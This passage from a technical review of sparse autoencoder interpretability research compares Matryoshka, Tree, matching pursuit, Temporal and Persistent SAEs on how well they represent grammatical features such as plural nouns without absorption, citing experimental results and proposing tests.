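They ran seven of these cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, and 197 latents were in the core in each of the last two cycles. As a control, they froze random directions in place of the core. The SAE almost stopped using those during training but kept using the 197.

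They then trained new SAEs around this core and compared them with standard Matryoshka SAEs. The new SAEs had less absorption and did better on RAVEL, which tests how cleanly latents separate the attributes of a named entity, but descriptions of their latents fitted much worse at the lowest L0. The sparsity limit did not apply to the core, so these SAEs could use extra active latents, which reduces absorption by itself. But the overall pattern was similar in a second set of SAEs where the limit also covered the core.

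The scoring rule is attractive for studying grammar because it selects latents by their effect on the model's predictions, and a plural noun clearly affects the form of the next verb. However, Martin-Linares and Ling don't report what the 197 latents represent. Freezing the encoder directions also leaves the thresholds free to change, so a plural latent in the core could fire on different nouns after each retraining.

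Their search for a good setting also bears on how reproducible the early latents are. When they allowed 20 to 80 active latents per token, few core latents survived from one cycle to the next, but the survival rate was much higher at 160 and 320. Bussmann and colleagues' most striking absorption result is at an L0 of 40, in the less stable range. A second training run at that sparsity may not reproduce a clean "plural noun" latent found in the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE.

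### Plural latents, early and late

Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Martin-Linares and Ling name a plural or past-tense latent in an early prefix. The best evidence on position comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov, who give the index numbers of their latents. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with Bussmann and colleagues' method and state the widths but not the prefix sizes. If they kept the standard proportions, the first prefix holds 1/32 of the dictionary, and the later groups add 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and the remainder. The latents for grammatical number that passed their test of effect on the verb would then fall into these groups.

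| Group | Pythia-70m (8,192 latents) | Gemma 2 2B (16,384) | Llama 3.1 8B (32,768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97, 108, 129, 226 | 18 | 440, 936 |
| Second | 365, 469 | 533 | 1121 |
| Third | 1173 | 2645 | 5548 (singular) |
| Fourth | 1972 | none | none |
| Fifth | none | none | none |

The assignment to groups is a guess, but the latents are early in the dictionary whatever the prefix sizes were. All eight in Pythia-70m are in the first quarter, which would happen about once in 65,000 times if position were random. However, early latents account for most of the firing, so almost any latent with a strong effect would tend to appear early.

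Ideally, the first prefix would contain one "plural noun" latent, and later latents would add meaning without adding the plural again. But in Pythia-70m, latent 108, for people, and latent 1173, for concrete objects, affect the verb equally strongly, although 1173 comes much later in the dictionary. If earlier latents already supplied the full plural on "lamps", a later latent that also added it would worsen the reconstruction. So the earlier latents probably supply little or none of the plural on such nouns, and the category seems to have split by meaning despite the nested losses.

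Hedging is another possible explanation for the early latents. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe latent 108 by the words with the highest values, so it could be a general plural detector that is strongest on words for people. They give no such description for latent 97, the strongest of the eight, and it might be the general latent. Running the encoder over a list of plural nouns would test both possibilities.

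Gemma and Llama come closer to the ideal, because a single latent (533 in Gemma, 440 in Llama) has the strongest effect on every type of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't train ordinary SAEs on the same embeddings, so we can't tell whether the Matryoshka design is responsible. The design doesn't guarantee a single latent, since the SAE for Pythia-70m also used it and had eight.

*Feature Hedging* includes a more direct test. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso made a part-of-speech dataset from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text, because they expected such broad categories to belong in the earliest prefixes. They measured how well the single best latent picks out a part of speech. Their comparison runs from an ordinary SAE to a standard Matryoshka SAE, which is almost exactly the comparison needed here. They plot the scores alongside those of the other tests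 and conclude that sparse probing works best near a multiplier of 0.75.

A gain on such a probe is better evidence about grammatical categories than a gain on first letters, because a latent that misses many nouns scores worse. But the gain doesn't show which prefix contains the best latent, or whether absorption causes that latent's remaining misses. The Penn Treebank's own tags separate singular from plural nouns and past-tense verbs from other forms, so the same approach could test the two categories that matter most here.

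### Why a low first-letter score isn't enough

A drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on first letters makes it more likely that the "plural noun" category also survives, but the first-letter result might not extend to plural nouns, for several reasons.

The clearest limitation is that the test uses a vocabulary list, which hides gaps on common words. If the first prefix included latents for the fifty most common plural nouns, and all of them had absorbed the plural feature, the general plural latent would miss only 0.5% of a list of 10,000 plural nouns but 46% of plural tokens in running text. Nobody seems to have checked whether the first-letter latents of Matryoshka SAEs have the same weakness on common words.

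The loss also ranks features by how much squared error they remove, which may have little relation to how much the model relies on them. A small component of the vector can determine whether the model predicts "are" or "is" and still remove too little error to be included in the first prefix. If "plural noun" were in the same outer group as "dogs", the nested losses would not protect it from absorption. The results on first letters are somewhat reassuring, because first letters also seem to be a small part of each word's vector, and Matryoshka SAEs still represent most of them with a single latent.

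In any SAE, absorption is also less useful for words such as "houses", which are sometimes verbs, so an ordinary SAE might have fewer gaps in its "plural noun" latent than in its "starts with S" latent. A Matryoshka SAE would then have fewer gaps to repair, and could help less with plurals than the first-letter scores imply.

A direct test would train ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on the same activations at matched L0 and several widths. For each prefix, one would find the best plural latent and measure its precision and recall separately on a list of distinct nouns and on running text. If an early prefix had high recall on both at widths where the ordinary SAE's recall had fallen, the Matryoshka SAE would have recovered the category. If recall stayed high on the word list but fell in running text, the latent would probably be missing common nouns. If the latent fired on every plural noun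 but much more strongly on nouns for people than on nouns for objects, the likely cause would be hedging.

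## Other designs that build in a hierarchy

The only structure in a Matryoshka SAE is the order of its latents. The order protects "plural noun" from latents in later groups, but it doesn't link "dogs" to "plural noun". Other designs build in a hierarchy by giving each latent a parent, choosing latents one after another, or separating latents that stay active over a passage from those that respond to a single word.

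### A parent for each latent

The autoencoder in *Tree SAE* divides its latents into two or four layers. A latent above the first layer can have one parent in a lower layer, and a latent with a parent can fire only on tokens where its parent fires. The losses are nested as in a Matryoshka SAE, with layers in place of groups.

Suppose "plural noun" is in the first of two layers and is the parent of "dogs" in the second. The vector for "dogs" is again $p + w$, where $p$ and $w$ each have length 1. The summed errors are as follows.

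| What happens on "dogs" | Matryoshka SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1 | 1 |
| "Dogs" has absorbed the plural and "plural noun" is off | 2 | 4 |

Absorption increases reconstruction error more in the tree because the "dogs" latent can't fire when its parent is off, so both reconstructions miss the whole word. The same rule keeps a "houses" latent under "plural noun" off when the word is a verb, so it can't add a plural that isn't there.

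A child latent can fire whenever its parent's activation is above zero. "Plural noun" could fire at 0.1 on "dogs" while the "dogs" latent supplied the other 0.9 of the plural, and the tree would then protect against absorption no better than a Matryoshka SAE. But this split gives no sparsity advantage under the Tree SAE's TopK rule, which counts a weakly active latent the same as a strongly active one.

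A more serious problem for grammar is that each latent has only one parent, while "dogs" is both a plural noun and a form of "dog". If the parent of a "dogs" latent is a latent for "dog", which also fires on the singular, the rule does nothing to keep the "plural noun" latent active. First-layer latents, which make up 6,144 of the 24,576 in the two-layer version, have no parent, so a latent for "people" could absorb the plural there, as it could in the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE.

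The method assigns latents to parents during training. Every few thousand steps, it sums the reconstruction error on the tokens where each potential parent fires and gives more children to parents with larger totals. It reassigns only latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. A "plural noun" latent would probably get many children, since it fires often and leaves most of each word unexplained.

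### Two conditions for a parent and child

*Tree SAE* also proposes a way to find parent and child latents in any SAE. Earlier work mostly checked whether the parent fires wherever the child does, which the paper calls activation coverage. This check can pair unrelated latents. One latent in the paper fires on about 20% of tokens with no recognizable theme, so it covers many unrelated, specific latents. Another fires on time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it covers a latent for those words.

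The paper therefore adds a second condition, that both latents must help rebuild the child's concept. The reconstruction score is

$$S = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and $d^*$ is the direction of the child's concept. A linear probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child fires supplies $d^*$. With the time latent as parent, two latents for more specific time expressions score high and the political latent scores low.

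However, the score can't detect absorption. If $d^*$ points along $p + w$, its similarity to "plural noun" is 0.71. Its similarity to the "dogs" latent is also 0.71 if that latent contains only the word, and higher if it has absorbed some of the plural, so the smaller value is 0.71 either way. Activation coverage detects full absorption, because "plural noun" then never fires on "dogs", but a "plural noun" latent that fired very weakly would meet both conditions.

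The probe may also suit narrow categories better than grammatical ones. The plural direction does little to help a probe separate "dogs" from all other tokens, including plurals such as "tables" and "ideas", so the probe's weights should mostly follow $w$. "Plural noun" would then score close to zero as a parent of "dogs", even in a perfect hierarchy.

The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with an L0 between 32 and 80. On first letters, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than either. Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs with 6,144 latents, and about the same with 49,152.

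To count real parent and child pairs, the researchers sampled 100 frequent latents as parents and checked whether the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that passed this test than the other designs did, though some of their built-in pairs failed. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents (latents that stop firing). None of these tests used grammatical labels.

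### Choosing latents one after another

An ordinary encoder computes all its activations at once from the same vector. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced this encoder with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing.

1. Start with the activation vector, minus a constant offset. This is the residual, the part that still needs explaining.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction and choose the latent with the largest one. That value becomes the latent's activation.
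3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the residual is at right angles to the direction just used. The method can therefore select a general direction such as $p$ first and the word's own direction in a later step. It suits hierarchies in which parents are at right angles to their children but siblings may overlap, a property Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality.

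The order depends on the strength of each component, though. Let the vector for "dogs" be $a\,p + b\,w$. If the dictionary has separate latents for $p$ and $w$, the plural is extracted first only if $a$ is larger than $b$. For spelling, the word would usually be extracted before its first letter, because the first letter is a small part of the word's vector.

The dictionary might also contain an absorbing latent along $(p + w)/\sqrt{2}$. Its dot product with the vector is $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, so matching pursuit chooses it before "plural noun" whenever $b$ is more than about $0.41a$. If $a = b$, this latent explains the whole vector in one step, and "plural noun" stays off because the residual has no plural component left. An ordinary SAE has to learn encoder weights that make this exception for "dogs", but matching pursuit makes it automatically.

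The matching pursuit SAE nevertheless avoided absorption on artificial data. Costa and colleagues used a tree of 20 features adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' toy model, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but gave siblings decoder directions that pointed partly away from each other, unlike those of the true features. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, but it too failed once the siblings overlapped strongly.

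Hedging could explain the Matryoshka result. If the parent's latent contains the average of its children, each child's latent only has to add its difference from that average. For three equally common siblings at right angles to each other, those differences have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The latents for "dogs" and "tables" would then look like partial opposites, even though the words are not.

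The advantage on artificial data did not carry over to a language model. *Tree SAE* tests matching pursuit SAEs on GPT-2 small, where they reconstructed the activations best of all the SAEs tested but did significantly worse than TopK on first-letter absorption and splitting. Their latents were also more similar to one another. We would expect this from the arithmetic for "dogs", since an absorbing latent is efficient and matching pursuit always picks the latent that explains the most. The artificial features were also built to be at right angles across levels, which is not guaranteed in GPT-2.

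Costa and colleagues ran their main tests on vision and vision-language models, where matching pursuit explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. They present the method as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a better SAE in general. Matching pursuit also needs more computation because it compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so an input with forty active latents takes forty comparisons instead of the one an ordinary encoder needs.

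### Separating topics from single words

The other two designs use word order. A topic such as plant biology usually lasts for many tokens, while a property such as "plural noun" applies to one. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, put the first 20% of the latents in a high-level group and the rest in a low-level group, with the nested losses of a Matryoshka SAE that has two prefixes. They then add a term that makes the high-level activations of neighbouring tokens alike. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations on token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term averages

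$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

over the texts in a batch, and adds the same quantity with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The term is small when a token's activations resemble those of the token before it and differ from those of tokens in other texts.

Bhalla and colleagues give "plural noun" as an example of a feature that should activate only on particular tokens. In "the dogs in the park", a high-level "plural noun" latent would turn on at "dogs" and off at "in". The added term penalizes such changes, so training should push the latent into the low-level group. The "dogs" latent belongs there for the same reason. No prefix boundary separates the two, so "plural noun" is no better protected from absorption than in an ordinary SAE.

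Their tests on part of speech partly support this. They trained probes on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m, with labels from spaCy, an automatic tagger. Temporal SAEs predicted part of speech about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and predicted topic much better. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information about part of speech was in the inner 20% of latents. In the Temporal SAE, the inner and outer latents predicted it about equally well, which suggests that the added term moved some grammatical information to the outer latents.

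Pushing the latents further towards topics made them worse at capturing grammar. In one variant for Pythia-160m, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour. The scores of probes limited to five latents then rose by 0.11 for identifying which text a token came from and fell by 0.10 for part of speech. Putting half of the latents in the high-level group lowered the part-of-speech score by 0.08.

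A probe on five latents can still score well if the category has split among them. The first-letter test, which does check for gaps, showed no benefit from the temporal term. The mean absorption fraction was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, and each letter split into an average of 2.19 latents in the Temporal SAE and 1.96 in the Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues write that their design has fewer split latents, but it had slightly more in this test. The differences are small compared with the spread they report, 0.16 for absorption.

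They also list more than fifty latents that fire specifically on "the" in a public Matryoshka SAE, so nested losses do not stop a function word from splitting by context. Three of these latents have index numbers below 300, and all the others are above 6,000. Latents in a Matryoshka dictionary are ordered by nested group, so these could form a hierarchy, with a few general "the" latents early on and many specific ones later. The hierarchy would be successful if the early latents still fired wherever the later ones did, but the list can't show whether they do.

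### A timescale for each latent

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each latent lasts. Every latent $j$ has a state that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's ordinary sparse activation on token $t$, and $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the states. When $\lambda_j$ is near zero, the state is just the current activation. When $\lambda_j$ is 0.9, the state takes about seven tokens to fall by half if the latent doesn't fire again.

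A "plural noun" latent should learn a $\lambda$ near zero, because otherwise it would add some of the plural to the words that follow "dogs". The "dogs" latent should also learn a low value, so the timescale separates both latents from topics but not from each other. Since this design also has no nested losses, training rewards absorbing the plural into "dogs" just as it does in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

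Some grammatical information lasts for several words. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that stays on throughout a relative clause after a plural subject. A slower latent might represent this well, but a fixed decay rate is a poor match because the verb must agree with the subject whether the clause has three words or ten. With a $\lambda$ of 0.9, only 35% of the state would remain after ten tokens unless the latent kept firing.

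Luo and colleagues did examine part of speech. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m, sorted the latents into five equal groups by $\lambda$, and sorted tokens into six categories, such as nouns, verbs and punctuation. For each group $Q$ and category $c$ they computed

$$U_{Q,c} = \frac{P(\text{token is in } c \mid \text{a latent in } Q \text{ fires})}{P(\text{token is in } c)},$$

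which is above 1 if the group favours the category. The fastest latents favoured nouns, and the slowest favoured punctuation and conjunctions.

Each group pools more than 3,000 latents, so the preference for nouns could come from one latent that fires on every noun or from thousands that each fire on a single noun. The examples of fast latents are mostly narrow, such as latents for the string "white", the phrase "all of", the abbreviation "U.S. Pat. No." and the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Luo and colleagues chose examples with high interpretability scores, so a general "noun" latent might still exist among the rest. But separating grammar from topic does not by itself prevent absorption, because the word-specific latents that absorb a grammatical category end up in the same group as the category.

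Anyone who scores these SAEs against grammatical labels should also use the activations $a$, not the states $h$. On a typical token, about 400 to 500 states are above zero, compared with about 22 activations. Even with a small $\lambda$, a "plural noun" latent's state would stay above zero on the words after "dogs", so scoring by the state would make the latent's precision look far worse than it is.

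### Tests, costs and the Matryoshka baseline

The table gives results on language models. The last two columns compare each design with Matryoshka SAEs unless another design is named. Numbers in the reconstruction column are shares of variance explained on Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Language models | Grammatical labels | First-letter absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | GPT-2 small | None | About equal | Better |
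| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 small | None in the main tests | Worse than TopK | Better |
| Temporal | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160m | Part-of-speech probes | 0.24 against 0.22 | 0.75 against 0.75 |
| Persistent | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160m | Firing rates by part of speech | Not in the main comparison | 0.73 against 0.72 |

The Temporal SAE did less well when Luo and colleagues trained their own version. It explained 0.70 of the variance on Gemma, compared with 0.72 for their Matryoshka SAE. The Persistent SAE's figure also needs a qualification, because its decoder reads hundreds of states per token. When Luo and colleagues restricted the decoder to the 20 largest entries, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs.

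Three of the four designs need only modest extra resources to train. A Tree SAE with 24,576 latents trains in less than three hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. A Temporal SAE must load the preceding token's activations along with each token's, so the same memory holds a smaller batch. A Persistent SAE adds only one number per latent but must process text in order, in stretches of 256 tokens.

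The Matryoshka SAEs in these comparisons may also be easier to match than the one Bussmann and colleagues tested, which had five prefixes. *Tree SAE* compares against versions with two or four prefixes, and Bhalla and colleagues use versions with two, as do Luo and colleagues. Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three prefixes than with five, so a design that ties with a two-prefix version might do worse than a five-prefix one.
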